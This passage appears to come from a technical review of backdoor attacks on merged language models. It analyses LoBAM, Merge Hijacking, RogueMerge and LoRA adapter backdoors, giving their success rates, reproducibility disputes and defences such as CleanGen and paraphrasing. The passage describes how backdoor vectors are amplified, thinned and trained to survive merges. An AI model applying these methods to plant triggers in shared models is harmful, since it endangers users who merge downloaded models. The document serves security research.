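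At an amplification of 2, almost none of the backdoor survived on Llama, but most of it survived on Qwen and Mistral. Across all tasks and algorithms, the ASR was 71.6% to 75.6% on Qwen and 78.6% to 87.6% on Mistral. A moderate amplification can therefore carry a backdoor into a merged language model, so the Llama result does not hold for language models in general.

A little arithmetic makes the results at 3.5 less surprising. If the user's coefficient is $c$ and the attacker amplifies the backdoor by $\lambda$, the merged model receives $c\lambda$ times the original backdoor. With a coefficient of one third,

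$$c\lambda = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 \approx 0.67 \qquad \text{and} \qquad c\lambda = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3.5 \approx 1.17.$$

At the higher setting, the merged model therefore contains slightly more of the malicious weight change than an ordinary backdoored model does, and the other task vectors evidently didn't interfere with it. At the lower setting, two thirds of the original change was enough for most prompts on Qwen and Mistral but for hardly any on Llama. Yuan and colleagues don't explain this difference.

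The contributed model carries the full amplification, which ruined it on Llama. It scored 0% on a yes-or-no task, much worse than guessing, so it can't have been choosing between the two answers. It may have answered every prompt with the target word, "merging", with or without the trigger. That would also give an ASR of 100%, since the ASR counts only triggered prompts. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often clean prompts produced the target word, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

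The merged Llama model at an amplification of 3.5 may have a milder form of the same problem. It scored 50.6% on MRPC and lost about 13 percentage points on QNLI and 25 on THSD compared with a clean merge. When merged with Model Breadcrumbs, however, it scored 84.4% on QNLI and 80.0% on THSD, close to a clean merge, while the ASR stayed at 100%. A user who checked only those two tasks would have missed the attack, although the MRPC score was only 50.0%.

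On Qwen, with an amplification of 2, the contributed model scored 69.2%, about 17 points below a clean one, so it looks mediocre rather than broken. Users normally have no clean version to compare it with, so a test on the advertised task might not raise suspicion unless the attacker had claimed a higher score. The lower score would still make the model less attractive to merge.

The comparison with *Merge Hijacking* at the same amplification is not quite fair to LoBAM, because the two attacks amplify different weight changes and Merge Hijacking then trains the model again on the attacker's task, including examples with the trigger. The complete Merge Hijacking procedure works better than LoBAM on these models, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the extra training.

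### What Merge Hijacking does differently

Like LoBAM, Merge Hijacking starts by subtracting a clean model from a backdoored one, but it trains both models on several text tasks at once. The backdoor is the same for every task, so the difference should contain a response to the trigger that doesn't depend on any particular task. These tasks don't need to overlap with those of the other contributors.

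The attack then thins the resulting backdoor vector by setting some of its changes to zero. It chooses these at random but, like DELLA, is more likely to keep large changes, and it scales up the remaining ones to compensate. It then enlarges the thinned vector, adds it to the base model and trains the result on the task that the attacker plans to advertise. This training makes the contributed model useful again, and still includes the trigger to preserve the backdoor.

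Yuan and colleagues assume that the backdoor vector is nearly orthogonal to the other contributors' task vectors and so won't interfere with them. They cite earlier papers for this but don't measure the angles in their own merges. Zhang and colleagues later measured an average cosine similarity of −0.01 between backdoor vectors and clean task vectors in language models, which supports the assumption.

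The table gives the range of ASRs over the three merged tasks.

| Base model | Task arithmetic | Model Breadcrumbs | DARE | DELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 91.8–92.6% | 94.0–94.6% | 95.4–96.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 100% | 89.2–90.2% | 95.8–96.4% | 94.2–95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 89.2–90.2% | 93.2–93.6% | 94.0–94.4% |

Yuan and colleagues summarise these results as "more than 90%", which is slightly too high for Model Breadcrumbs on two of the base models. Qwen and Mistral also have identical rates under Model Breadcrumbs on all three tasks. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set may be a copying mistake, but most of the backdoor survived either way.

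Unlike on CLIP, the ASR hardly differed between the attacker's task and the other two, presumably because the target word is the same in all three tasks and the model only has to recognise the trigger.

The backdoor had little effect on clean performance. On Llama, the contributed model scored 80.8% on MRPC, the same as a clean one, and on Qwen and Mistral it was within half a percentage point of the clean model's score. A user who tested the contributed model on its advertised task would have found nothing wrong with it. The merged models scored at most 3.4 points below the corresponding clean merge on every task.

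However, when Zhang and colleagues re-tested Merge Hijacking on Llama-3-8B in 2026, they measured an attack success rate of 0%.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on Llama with task arithmetic, removing one part at a time. Without thinning, the ASR fell from 100% to about 34%. Clean performance also fell on all three tasks, to 65.2% on MRPC and about 78% on the other two. They conclude that thinning removes noise from the backdoor vector.

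This explanation is hard to reconcile with their other results. The attack scales up the changes it keeps, so thinning leaves the vector's average effect about the same, and dropping changes at random should add some noise. The ASR also stayed at 100% whether the attack kept about 30% or 80% of the changes. It would be strange for the ASR to stay constant over that range and then drop to a third when the attack keeps all the changes.

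A steep threshold could explain part of the collapse. When Yuan and colleagues raised the amplification from 1.5 to 1.8, the ASR on MRPC jumped from 55.6% to 99.6%. If the attack without thinning fell just short of such a threshold, a small difference in the vector's strength could change the ASR a lot. The experiments don't test this directly.

In the same series of tests, the ASR at an amplification of 1 was 0% on MRPC but 100% on QNLI and THSD. This is also odd, since one would expect the opposite when the attacker trains the backdoor on MRPC in the final step, and the three rates are almost equal in nearly every other test. Yuan and colleagues don't comment on the result, so it would be unwise to read much into the exact values.

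Amplification lowers clean performance in Merge Hijacking, as it does in LoBAM. At an amplification of 3, the merged model scored 69.0% on MRPC, 69.8% on QNLI and 75.0% on THSD. The QNLI score is slightly below LoBAM's at the higher amplification of 3.5. But Merge Hijacking has the advantage of already reaching 100% attack success at an amplification of 2, where clean performance drops only a little.

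The final training step improved usefulness but did not affect the ASR, which was 100% with or without it. Yuan and colleagues write that this step mainly helps the attacker's own task, but in their results it helped other tasks more. It raised the merged model's score by 3.8 points on MRPC, 6.4 on THSD and 12.4 on QNLI. Presumably, it repairs general damage from the amplified vector as well as teaching the advertised task.

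The attack depended less on using several training tasks than expected from its design. With only one task in the first step, the ASR was still about 87%, although clean performance on QNLI and THSD was 13 to 15 points lower than with four. Each additional task also added examples, so the improvement could come from more data rather than more variety.

Two further tests varied how much the merge diluted the backdoor. The ASR stayed at 100% when the number of merged tasks rose from two to six. When Yuan and colleagues instead changed the attacker's share of a three-model merge, the ASR was still high at a share of 0.2 but low at smaller shares. Merge Hijacking therefore has a threshold, as in the toy example, and it is lower than the coefficient an ordinary three-model merge would use. A user could in principle stay below this threshold by giving an unfamiliar model a very small share, but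 would also lose most of what that model contributes, since performance on MRPC was close to random guessing at such shares.

### Maths, code and public models

The three standard tasks require a short answer from a fixed set, so they resemble classification. Yuan and colleagues also tested two tasks with longer answers. They trained a malicious version of Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and merged it with a public model fine-tuned for code. The attack success rate was 97.4% on GSM8K and 93.0% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

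The backdoored merge performed no worse on clean inputs than a merge without the attack. It solved 63.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 61.5% for the clean merge, and 14% of CodeContests problems at the first attempt, compared with 12%. An attack shouldn't make a model better at maths or programming, so these differences are probably due to chance.

This shows that the trigger still works when the prompt calls for reasoning or code, but not that the attacker can control a long answer. Yuan and colleagues mention no change to the target output, so a successful attack presumably still meant the model wrote "merging" instead of solving the problem. The merge also contained only two models, so the attacker's coefficient would be one half if the shares were equal.

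Yuan and colleagues also merged a malicious Llama 3.1 model with two public maths models, one of them NVIDIA's OpenMath2. The ASR was 81.2% on MRPC and 76.8% on GSM8K, well below the 100% of the standard three-model merge. Clean performance was 73.2% on MRPC and 75.2% on GSM8K, compared with 77.8% and 74.8% for the clean merge. The clean merge's MRPC score is identical to that in the main experiment, although the base model and the other contributors had changed, so the researchers may have reused it.

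The lower ASR is probably more realistic. In the main experiments, the researchers trained every clean contributor themselves, with LoRA and only 500 examples per task. Public models have usually had much more training. The second maths model, for instance, was trained on 50,000 examples, judging by its name. More training generally produces larger task vectors, and in Yin and colleagues' image experiments, LoBAM did worse under one merging algorithm when the clean contributors had larger task vectors. Larger task vectors could have lowered the ASR here too, as could the choice of tasks or the newer base model.

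An ASR of around 80% is still a serious problem for the user. The figure comes from just one combination of public models. Yuan and colleagues report no results for LoBAM or BadNets with the same models.

### An earlier attack on shared LoRA adapters

Liu, Liu and colleagues merged backdoored and clean versions of a language model and found that the backdoor survived (*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, March 2024). Merge Hijacking came more than a year later, although Yuan and colleagues call it the first backdoor attack on model merging in language models.

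Liu and colleagues worked with LoRA adapters, small files that hold only the changes learned in fine-tuning. An adapter for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the whole model, so people can easily share adapters and combine several on one base model. They trained one adapter for maths and one for programming, and gave each of them one of two backdoors. The first made the model mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. The second made it answer questions about Joe Biden negatively, which they measured by having GPT-3.5 score the answers for positivity from 0 to 100.

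They then merged each backdoored adapter with the clean adapter for the other task.

| Backdoored adapter | "Amazon" rate, alone | "Amazon" rate, merged | Positivity, alone | Positivity, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 92.5% | 80% | 31.79 | 45.38 |
| Programming | 85% | 55% | 29.74 | 60 |

Merging two clean adapters gave an "Amazon" rate of 0% and a positivity score of 78.33. All four backdoors therefore survived to some degree, and the maths adapter kept more of its effect. The "Amazon" rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test had only about 40 questions. If so, the fall from 92.5% to 80% is a difference of five answers.

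These backdoors survived without any special design, whereas BadNets vanished completely in Yuan and colleagues' merges. The merging method probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues added the two parts of the adapters separately before multiplying them. With 1 for the clean adapter and 2 for the backdoored one, the result is

$$W_0 + (B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1.$$

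The backdoored adapter's change, $B_2A_2$, appears at full strength, with a coefficient of 1 instead of one half or one third. The clean adapter and the two mixed terms at the end, which neither training run had produced, weakened the backdoor. Liu and colleagues conclude that a backdoor persists when other adapters are present, but their experiments support this only for merges that don't scale the adapters down. When Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored language model with a clean one, the backdoor almost vanished.

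Liu and colleagues also used merging to build the attack. They trained an adapter that contained only the backdoor and merged it into a clean maths adapter without any further training. The merged adapter mentioned Amazon in 90% of the relevant answers, and its score on a maths test barely changed, from 30.2% to 29.9%. An attacker could use this method to add a backdoor to somebody else's popular adapter and upload the result.

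Yuan and colleagues cite the 2024 work only to support the assumption that backdoor and task vectors are orthogonal. Their claim to be first is reasonable if it means the first attack on language models designed to survive an unknown merging algorithm with unknown coefficients. But they were not the first to present evidence that a language model can pass on a backdoor through a merge, because Liu and colleagues did so in March 2024. The conference version of that work, *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), came out in November 2025, four months after *Merge Hijacking*.

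## From a class label to a specific text

In the main tests of Merge Hijacking, the model only had to output the word "merging", which is one or two tokens long, so the task was close to choosing a class. If the attacker wants a web address or a whole sentence, the model has to get many tokens right in a row, and merging can disturb each one.

### Every token has to come out right

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a text of $T$ tokens has probability $p^T$ if every token has the same probability $p$. The table uses made-up values of $p$, 0.99 before a merge and 0.95 after it.

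| | 1 token | 5 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging, $p = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| After merging, $p = 0.95$ | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.08 |

If a merge lowers the probability $p$ of producing each target token from 0.99 to 0.95, the attack success rate (ASR) for a one-token target would fall by only four percentage points. For a 50-token target, it would fall from 61% to 8%. The attack fails half the time when the target is $\ln 2 / (-\ln p)$ tokens long, which is about 69 tokens at $p = 0.99$ and about 14 at $p = 0.95$.

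This drift does much less harm to ordinary answers, because most questions can be answered acceptably in many ways. An answer with "roughly" in place of "about" is just as good. A merged model can therefore keep its clean performance and still fail to reproduce a fixed text.

In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why earlier attacks fail on language models. The first, they argue, is that even a small shift in the weights compounds from token to token and quickly ruins the attack.

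The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that merging affects all tokens equally. In a backdoored model, the first token is probably the hardest to produce, because it is where the model departs from its ordinary answer. Once the model has written the start of a memorised text, the rest tends to follow. If the first of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.80 and the other 49 have 0.999 each, the whole text has a probability of 0.76. If merging lowers the first token's probability to 0.30 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of the whole text falls to 0.29. For a five-token target, it would be about 0.30.

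People also often set a language model to take the most probable token at every step instead of sampling. Each step then works like a classifier whose classes are the vocabulary, and the earlier toy example applies to each token separately. Suppose the target has three tokens, each with a margin of −4 in the base model, and the backdoor adds 20, 14 and 10 to these margins at full weight. The tokens then need coefficients above 0.2, 0.29 and 0.4. In a merge at 0.3, the model gets the first two right and the third wrong. The whole text needs a coefficient above 0.4, the highest of the three thresholds, and a longer text is more likely to contain a token with a high threshold.

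Compounding can't be the only reason backdoors fade in language models. When Yuan and colleagues merged an ordinary BadNets model, its attack success rate also fell to 0%, even though the target output was a single word.

### A loss on hidden features covers a single step

BadMerging's interpolation loss trains a mixture of two embeddings, which is enough in CLIP because one embedding determines the whole answer. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which determines only the probabilities of the next token. The model computes a new hidden state from the longer text after writing each token.

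To write a five-token target, a model must produce five hidden states, each leading to a different token. If training shapes only the first, the model may start the target correctly and then continue with whatever it would ordinarily write.

The usual loss for training language models covers every step:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct token $y_t$, given the correct earlier tokens. An attacker could combine this loss with BadMerging's idea by mixing the hidden states of two models at every step and comparing each mixture with the token that should come next. A loss on hidden features can therefore still be useful for text, but it has to include the target sequence.

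In a single step of text generation, the model compares its hidden state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, much as CLIP compares a picture with class names. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Merging therefore left the vocabulary vectors unchanged, just as it leaves CLIP's text encoder unchanged.

Unlike CLIP, a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. During training, those earlier tokens are always the correct beginning of the target. In use, they are whatever the model has written, so after one wrong token it is continuing a text that never occurred in the backdoor's training data. The loss above does not train it to return to the target.

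None of this fully explains why Yuan and colleagues' adapted version of BadMerging had an attack success rate of 0% before any merge. Their target was so short that a loss on the first hidden state would have covered most or all of it.

### Triggers made of words

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with an input embedding, a list of numbers. An attacker can calculate how small changes to these numbers would affect the target output, as they can with the pixels of an image.

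The improved embedding is hard to turn back into text because it usually lies between the embeddings of real tokens, so it can't be typed into a prompt. Replacing it with the nearest real token may undo the improvement. Zhang and colleagues use small changes to embeddings to help their attack work on varied prompts, not to find a trigger. They warn that larger changes can produce embeddings that don't match any real text.

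An attacker can instead search for a trigger among real tokens. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the size that Liquid AI uses, there are about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ possible five-token triggers. The calculation on embeddings can suggest promising replacements, so the attacker doesn't have to try them all, but each step still replaces whole tokens rather than adjusting them gradually. The trigger also has to do more than BadMerging's patch, which only has to push a picture past a boundary between classes. To produce a ten-token text, the trigger has to make the base model rank the right token first ten times.

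Yuan and colleagues did not tune their triggers, but suggest doing so in future work. Without a tuned trigger, the malicious weights alone have to produce the backdoor behavior, as in the sparse BadNets attack on images.

Even without tuning, the kind of trigger had a large effect on the ASR after merging. Yuan and colleagues tried four kinds in the standard three-model merge on Llama-3-8B. The symbol trigger was a pair of dollar signs, and the grammar trigger rewrote the prompt into an unusual sentence structure, as in *Hidden Killer*. The table gives the ASR on the three tasks from the previous section.

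| Trigger | MRPC | QNLI | THSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed sentence | 87.6% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| Unusual grammar | 78.2% | 78.6% | 77.8% |
| Two symbols | 54.2% | 56.0% | 53.4% |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model is more sensitive to words than to special characters, especially when it learns from few examples with LoRA. Sentences and grammatical patterns carry meaning of their own, which could interfere with the backdoor. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't include the ASR before merging, so the symbol trigger's 54% might come from a backdoor that the contributed model never learned properly. The ranking could mainly reflect how easily the model learns each trigger, with little effect from merging.

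The comparison also favours the rare word, because it was the default trigger in the experiments that compared amplification factors, and the other triggers might need stronger amplification. None of the triggers harmed clean performance much, which stayed between 74.2% and 75.4% on MRPC.

### Longer target outputs

Yuan and colleagues also found that the ASR fell on all three tasks as the target output got longer. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but they attribute it to the merged model's tendency to stop early and cut off longer targets, because the models that went into it had learned tasks with very short answers.

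A language model stops by choosing a special end token, so stopping early also means choosing one wrong token. But if small errors accumulate, the model should go wrong at many different places in the text, whereas if the model tends to give short answers, most failures should occur where an ordinary answer would have ended. In the second case, merging models that write essays or code would do less damage to a long target than merging models that answer "equivalent" or "not equivalent".

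Clean performance also fell as the target grew longer. Neither explanation covers this, because the model doesn't have to produce the target on clean prompts. Perhaps a longer target adds more tokens to the training loss, so the backdoor takes up a larger part of what the model learns.

In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues merged two malicious models with different triggers. The second model's target was a full sentence, "I can't answer this question." They report success rates of 74.8%, 84.2% and 84.2% for one backdoor and 71.6%, 85.4% and 85.4% for the other. But the same six numbers appear in the same order elsewhere in the paper as clean performance scores in a test of a defence, almost certainly because of a copying mistake. These rates therefore can't be used as evidence about a sentence-length target.

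### Reaching other people's tasks gets easier

A fixed text simplifies the attacker's job in one respect. BadMerging's off-task attack depends on a class name from another contributor's list, but a language model can write "merging" in reply to any prompt, whatever the correct answers are.

The distinction between on-task and off-task attacks then matters much less. When Yuan and colleagues changed which of the three tasks the attacker trained on, the ASR remained 100% on all three. Zhang and colleagues later found the same with more varied tasks. Their attacker contributed an instruction-following model, and the backdoor worked at least 99% of the time on maths, multilingual and medical prompts. Contributing a medical or multilingual model instead made almost no difference.

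A fixed text that ignores the prompt is also easy to notice. Someone who asks a maths question and gets the word "merging" knows something is wrong, whereas a speed-limit sign misread as a stop sign looks like a normal result. An attacker gains most from text that fits into many answers, such as a link, or from a wrong but believable answer.

Yuan and colleagues also tested a believable wrong answer, with a flipped-label target that required the model to give the wrong label whenever the trigger appeared. The ASR was 95.8% to 96.4% across the three tasks, slightly below the 100% for the fixed word. Their prompts name the two possible answers, so the model could learn a general rule of picking the other option, whatever the task. This could explain the high ASR even if an attacker generally needs to know the other tasks' labels. The rule wouldn't help on a task with open answers.

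Ordinary errors may also account for part of this success. The merged model got about a quarter of the MRPC prompts wrong without the trigger, and if those mistakes counted as successes, the success rate would have been well above zero even without a backdoor.

### A re-test with a web address as the target

*RogueMerge* (Zhang et al., June 2026, since revised) contains the most demanding test so far of whether a backdoor can make a merged language model write a specific text. The trigger was again an unusual word, but the target output was a short web address. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the exact address, a sensible rule because a link with one wrong character leads somewhere else.

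The standard merge combined four versions of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for instruction following, maths, multilingual questions and medical questions. The attacker contributed the instruction-following model. Zhang and colleagues tested each merged model on 100 prompts from the attacker's domain and 300 from the other three. They used task arithmetic, TIES, DELLA and AIM, an algorithm that adjusts the merged weights according to the network's internal activity.

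RogueMerge compares its attack of the same name with LoBAM, Merge Hijacking and ordinary backdoor fine-tuning. Merge Hijacking and ordinary fine-tuning had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% in every domain after merging with any of the four algorithms, the same as a merge with no attack. The table gives the ASR of the other two attacks on the attacker's own domain and on the other domains.

| Merging algorithm | LoBAM, own domain | LoBAM, other domains | RogueMerge, own domain | RogueMerge, other domains |
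|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 13% | 38.7% | 100% | 99% |
| TIES | 26% | 69.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| DELLA | 45% | 73.7% | 100% | 100% |
| AIM | 6% | 25.3% | 100% | 99% |
| Average | 22.5% | 51.9% | 100% | 99.3% |

Every attack had an ASR of 100% in the contributed model, so the zeros for Merge Hijacking and ordinary fine-tuning mean that the merge removed a working backdoor. The fine-tuning result confirms what Yuan and colleagues found with BadNets. An ordinary backdoor doesn't survive this kind of merge in a language model, whether the target is one word or a web address.

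The LoBAM results also fit the earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues found that its ASR on Llama jumped from almost zero to 100% as the amplification increased, and the middling rates here suggest a backdoor near its threshold, strong enough to work on only some prompts. The attack's weakness was again the contributed model's poor performance. On instruction following, the LoBAM model scored only 71% of the base model's score, while a clean contributed model scored 226%. A user who downloads a model for its ability to follow instructions would be unlikely to keep one that does this worse than the base model.

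Surprisingly, LoBAM did better outside the attacker's domain than inside it, but the labels "inside" and "outside" may be misleading. Zhang and colleagues trained LoBAM's backdoor on a separate dataset (they give maths as an example) and then added the result to the instruction-following model. If they used maths, a third of the prompts outside the attacker's domain closely resembled the backdoor's training prompts.

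Compounding errors explain the zeros less well than they seem to. If the address has ten tokens and the model samples each one according to its probability, the average probability per token has to fall below about 0.63 for the whole address to appear less than 1% of the time, which is more than a minor drift. If the model always picks the most probable token, a small drift could produce the zeros, but only if, on every prompt, at least one token of the address is no longer the most probable.

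A simpler explanation may be that the merged models never started writing the address. An exact-match score records the same failure whether a model writes none of the address or gets only the last few characters wrong. Counting the answers that contain part of the address would show how much of the failure is due to compounding.

### Why Merge Hijacking scored 100% in one study and 0% in the other

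Yuan and colleagues reported 100% for Merge Hijacking with task arithmetic on Llama-3-8B, while Zhang and colleagues reported 0% for it with the same algorithm and base model. Both used an unusual word as the trigger, and in both the backdoor worked perfectly before the merge. The table lists the main differences between the studies.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
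| Target output | The word "merging" | A short web address |
| Models in the merge | Three | Four |
| Merging coefficient | About one third | 0.3 |
| Training examples for each clean model | 500 | 20,000 |
| Tasks in the merge | Choosing between two answers | Mostly writing longer answers |
| Tasks used to build the backdoor vector | Four | One |
| Thinning of the backdoor vector | Yes | Not mentioned |

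Some of these differences, such as the lower coefficient, can't explain much by themselves. With the attack's usual amplification of 2, a merge at 0.3 receives $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ times the original backdoor. Yuan and colleagues tested an amplification of 1.8 with a coefficient of one third, which gives the same 0.6, and still measured an ASR of at least 99.6%. The number of models can't explain much either, since their ASR stayed at 100% with as many as six tasks. Building the backdoor from a single task lowered the ASR only to about 87%.

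Leaving out the thinning step would matter more, since the ASR fell to about 34% when Yuan and colleagues did so. Zhang and colleagues describe their version as adding the difference between a backdoored and a clean model to the base model, then fine-tuning the result. They don't mention thinning, but they write that they kept the original settings, so they may have included the step without describing it.

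The amount of training is perhaps the most important difference. Clean contributors trained on 20,000 examples probably have larger task vectors than those trained on 500, and larger vectors are more likely to disturb the backdoor. The success rate of Yuan and colleagues' own attack fell to about 80% when they merged their backdoored model with public models.

More training may also weaken the backdoor inside the malicious model. Merge Hijacking's final training on the advertised task rewards the model for responding to the trigger at a coefficient of 1, but it doesn't preserve the extra strength the backdoor needs at 0.3. In the toy example, amplification raises the margin at a coefficient of 1 from 6 to 16. The final training could reduce it to 6 again without noticeably affecting the contributed model. It might remove little of the extra margin if it is short, but all of it if it is long.

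The LoBAM result suggests the same. LoBAM adds its amplified vector after ordinary training, so no later training stage can weaken it, and part of its backdoor survived in the same merges where Merge Hijacking's disappeared. But this reduced the contributed model's score to 71% of the base model's, while the Merge Hijacking model reached 162%. The comparison is only suggestive because Zhang and colleagues searched for a good amplification factor for LoBAM and say they otherwise kept the original settings.

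That matters because Merge Hijacking has a steep threshold, and an attack tuned just above one can fail completely when several conditions worsen slightly at once. Zhang and colleagues write that tuning the rival attacks for each objective brought only marginal gains, which counts against this explanation, but they give no figures for the tuned versions.

The longer target probably also contributed. Yuan and colleagues had already found that their attack weakens as the target gets longer, and a web address is longer than one word.

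Both results could therefore be correct under their own conditions. Rivals re-implemented Merge Hijacking for the second study, just as Yuan and colleagues had re-implemented BadMerging for the first. Researchers who propose a new attack have little incentive to make an old one work as well as it can. The re-test of Merge Hijacking is still more informative than that of BadMerging, because the backdoor at least worked before the merge. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to start from the original code and change the target, the amount of training and the other contributors one at a time.

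Chen and colleagues also re-ran Merge Hijacking, changing its aim from a fixed text to harmful answers. They found the attack unstable, and its success dropped sharply under several merging methods when they merged three models.

### Training the backdoor for the merge

RogueMerge avoids this fragility by training the malicious model against simulated merges, so that the backdoor works across a range of merging coefficients and despite interference from other models. Its results show that autoregressive decoding doesn't protect a merged language model, since a backdoor can make it write an exact text almost every time without a tuned trigger.

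The near-perfect rates apply to Llama-3-8B with the usual settings. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the ASR was 73% in the attacker's own domain and 88.7% in the others. Across all prompts, it was 79.2% on Qwen3 and 100% on IBM's Granite 3.3-8B. The attack also weakened when the merge was less favourable. Giving the clean models coefficients between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of 0.3 lowered the ASR from 99.3% to 85.5%. Starting the clean models from a further pre-trained version of Llama lowered it to 84.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute that drop to backdoors being especially sensitive to weight changes, which agrees with their diagnosis.

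The malicious model would also look attractive to a user. Before the merge, its instruction-following score was 232% of the base model's, slightly above the clean model's 226%. The table compares the task arithmetic merges. Each task is scored differently, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Base model | Merge of clean models | Merge with RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 20.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 |
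| Maths | 53.6 | 60.5 | 61.5 |
| Multilingual questions | 43.4 | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| Medical questions | 15.2 | 19.1 | 20.1 |

The backdoored merge was clearly better at following instructions and about equal on the other tasks. Training against simulated merges probably helps both the backdoor and the model's useful abilities survive merging. Someone who tries several contributed models and keeps the one with the best merged scores would tend to choose the malicious one.

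All the RogueMerge figures are self-reported, and no other group appears to have reproduced them yet. They are also for a short target. If Yuan and colleagues' finding about length applies here, a paragraph would be harder to preserve than a web address, although an attacker who can insert a working link may not need a paragraph.

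## Defences and checks for people who merge models

Merging with enough clean models removes most ordinary backdoors, so defences matter mainly against attacks built to survive a merge. Researchers have tried general backdoor defences on merged language models, with mixed results. Three defences designed for merging do better in some tests, but all of those tests used CLIP.

### Three defences on a merged Llama

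Yuan and colleagues tested three defences against Merge Hijacking on their standard merge of three Llama-3-8B models. Paraphrasing and CleanGen are applied while the model is in use, and fine-pruning changes the merged weights beforehand. The target output was the fixed word "merging", except in a second test of CleanGen, where it was the wrong label. Each cell gives the percentages for the sentence-pair task (MRPC), the question task (QNLI) and the hate-speech task (THSD), in that order.

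| Defence | Target output | ASR | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed word | 100 / 100 / 100 | 74.4 / 84.6 / 84.8 |
| Paraphrasing | Fixed word | 39.4 / 38.4 / 45.0 | 74.0 / 83.2 / 82.8 |
| CleanGen | Fixed word | 0 / 0 / 0 | 65.2 / 59.4 / 56.8 |
| Fine-pruning | Fixed word | 100 / 100 / 100 | 71.6 / 85.4 / 85.4 |
| None | Flipped label | 95.8 / 96.4 / 95.8 | 74.4 / 84.4 / 84.2 |
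| CleanGen | Flipped label | 72.4 / 70.0 / 71.4 | 69.8 / 66.8 / 61.0 |

In the paraphrasing defence, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote every prompt before it went to the merged model. The backdoor doesn't fire if the new wording omits the trigger. This cut the ASR to about 40% and lowered clean performance by at most two points. The trigger was a rare word, and in the remaining 40% of prompts GPT-3.5-turbo probably kept it, perhaps because it resembled a name or an abbreviation. If rewriting attempts failed independently, three in a row would fail only about 6% of the time. But a word that looks like a name the first time will probably look like one again, so rewriting each prompt several times may help less than that figure suggests. Paraphrasing also requires running a second language model on every prompt, and Yuan and colleagues describe the extra computation as significant.

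CleanGen checks the output instead of the prompt. It compares the merged model with a reference model, a second language model that presumably lacks the backdoor. For each token $y_t$ that the merged model proposes, CleanGen computes a suspicion score:

$$s_t = \frac{P_{\text{merged}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

If a token's score is above a threshold, CleanGen replaces it with the reference model's token. Yuan and colleagues set the threshold at 20. CleanGen could then replace only tokens to which the reference model gave a probability below 0.05, because a probability can't exceed 1.

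CleanGen always removed the word "merging", which is a very unlikely answer to a question about two sentences. It was less effective against flipped labels, lowering the attack success rate (ASR) only from about 96% to about 71%. The prompt names both possible answers, so a reference model can easily give the wrong one a probability above 0.05.

Some of that 71% is ordinary mistakes, which also count as successful attacks here. With CleanGen running, the merged model got 30% to 39% of clean prompts wrong, so the backdoor added roughly 32 to 42 percentage points.

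CleanGen caused many of those mistakes. In the fixed-word test, clean performance on hate speech dropped from 84.8% to 56.8%, not far above guessing. Yuan and colleagues had fine-tuned the reference model to sort news by topic rather than on the merged tasks, so CleanGen probably replaced many correct answers along with the bad ones. A reference model trained on those tasks should do less damage, but someone who already had a trustworthy model for all of them would have little reason to merge.

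Fine-pruning fine-tunes the merged model on clean data and then removes part of the network. This test used 100 clean examples per task and removed 20% of every layer, and the ASR was still 100% after both steps. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor. The clean scores for fine-pruning are less certain, because the same six numbers also appear as success rates in the test with two malicious models.

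Both CleanGen and a person reading the output can catch unrelated fixed text more easily than a plausible wrong answer. In theory, CleanGen's calculation should also flag an unfamiliar web address. A wrong label is one of the answers the user expects to see, so detecting it requires knowing the right answer.

These results come from one attack on one merged model, and the attack's designers ran the tests. They had no particular incentive to find the best reference model or settings for each defence.

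### Backdoor succession and backdoor transfer

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a backdoor can affect a merge. In backdoor succession, a contributed model's backdoor persists in the merged model. In backdoor transfer, the backdoor spreads to the task of a clean contributed model, so triggered inputs for that task give the target output more often than they did before the merge.

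The experiments used merges of six CLIP models, two or four of which had backdoors. Most of the backdoors came from TrojViT, an older image attack not specific to merging. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for two merges by simple averaging, each with two backdoored models. RESISC45 contains aerial scenes, EuroSAT contains satellite images, SVHN contains house numbers, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

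| Task | Separate clean model | Merge, RESISC45 and EuroSAT models backdoored | Merge, MNIST and car models backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 | 42.11 | 86.16 | 15.73 |
| EuroSAT | 24.37 | 100 | 85.63 |
| SVHN | 36.24 | 73.15 | 89.36 |

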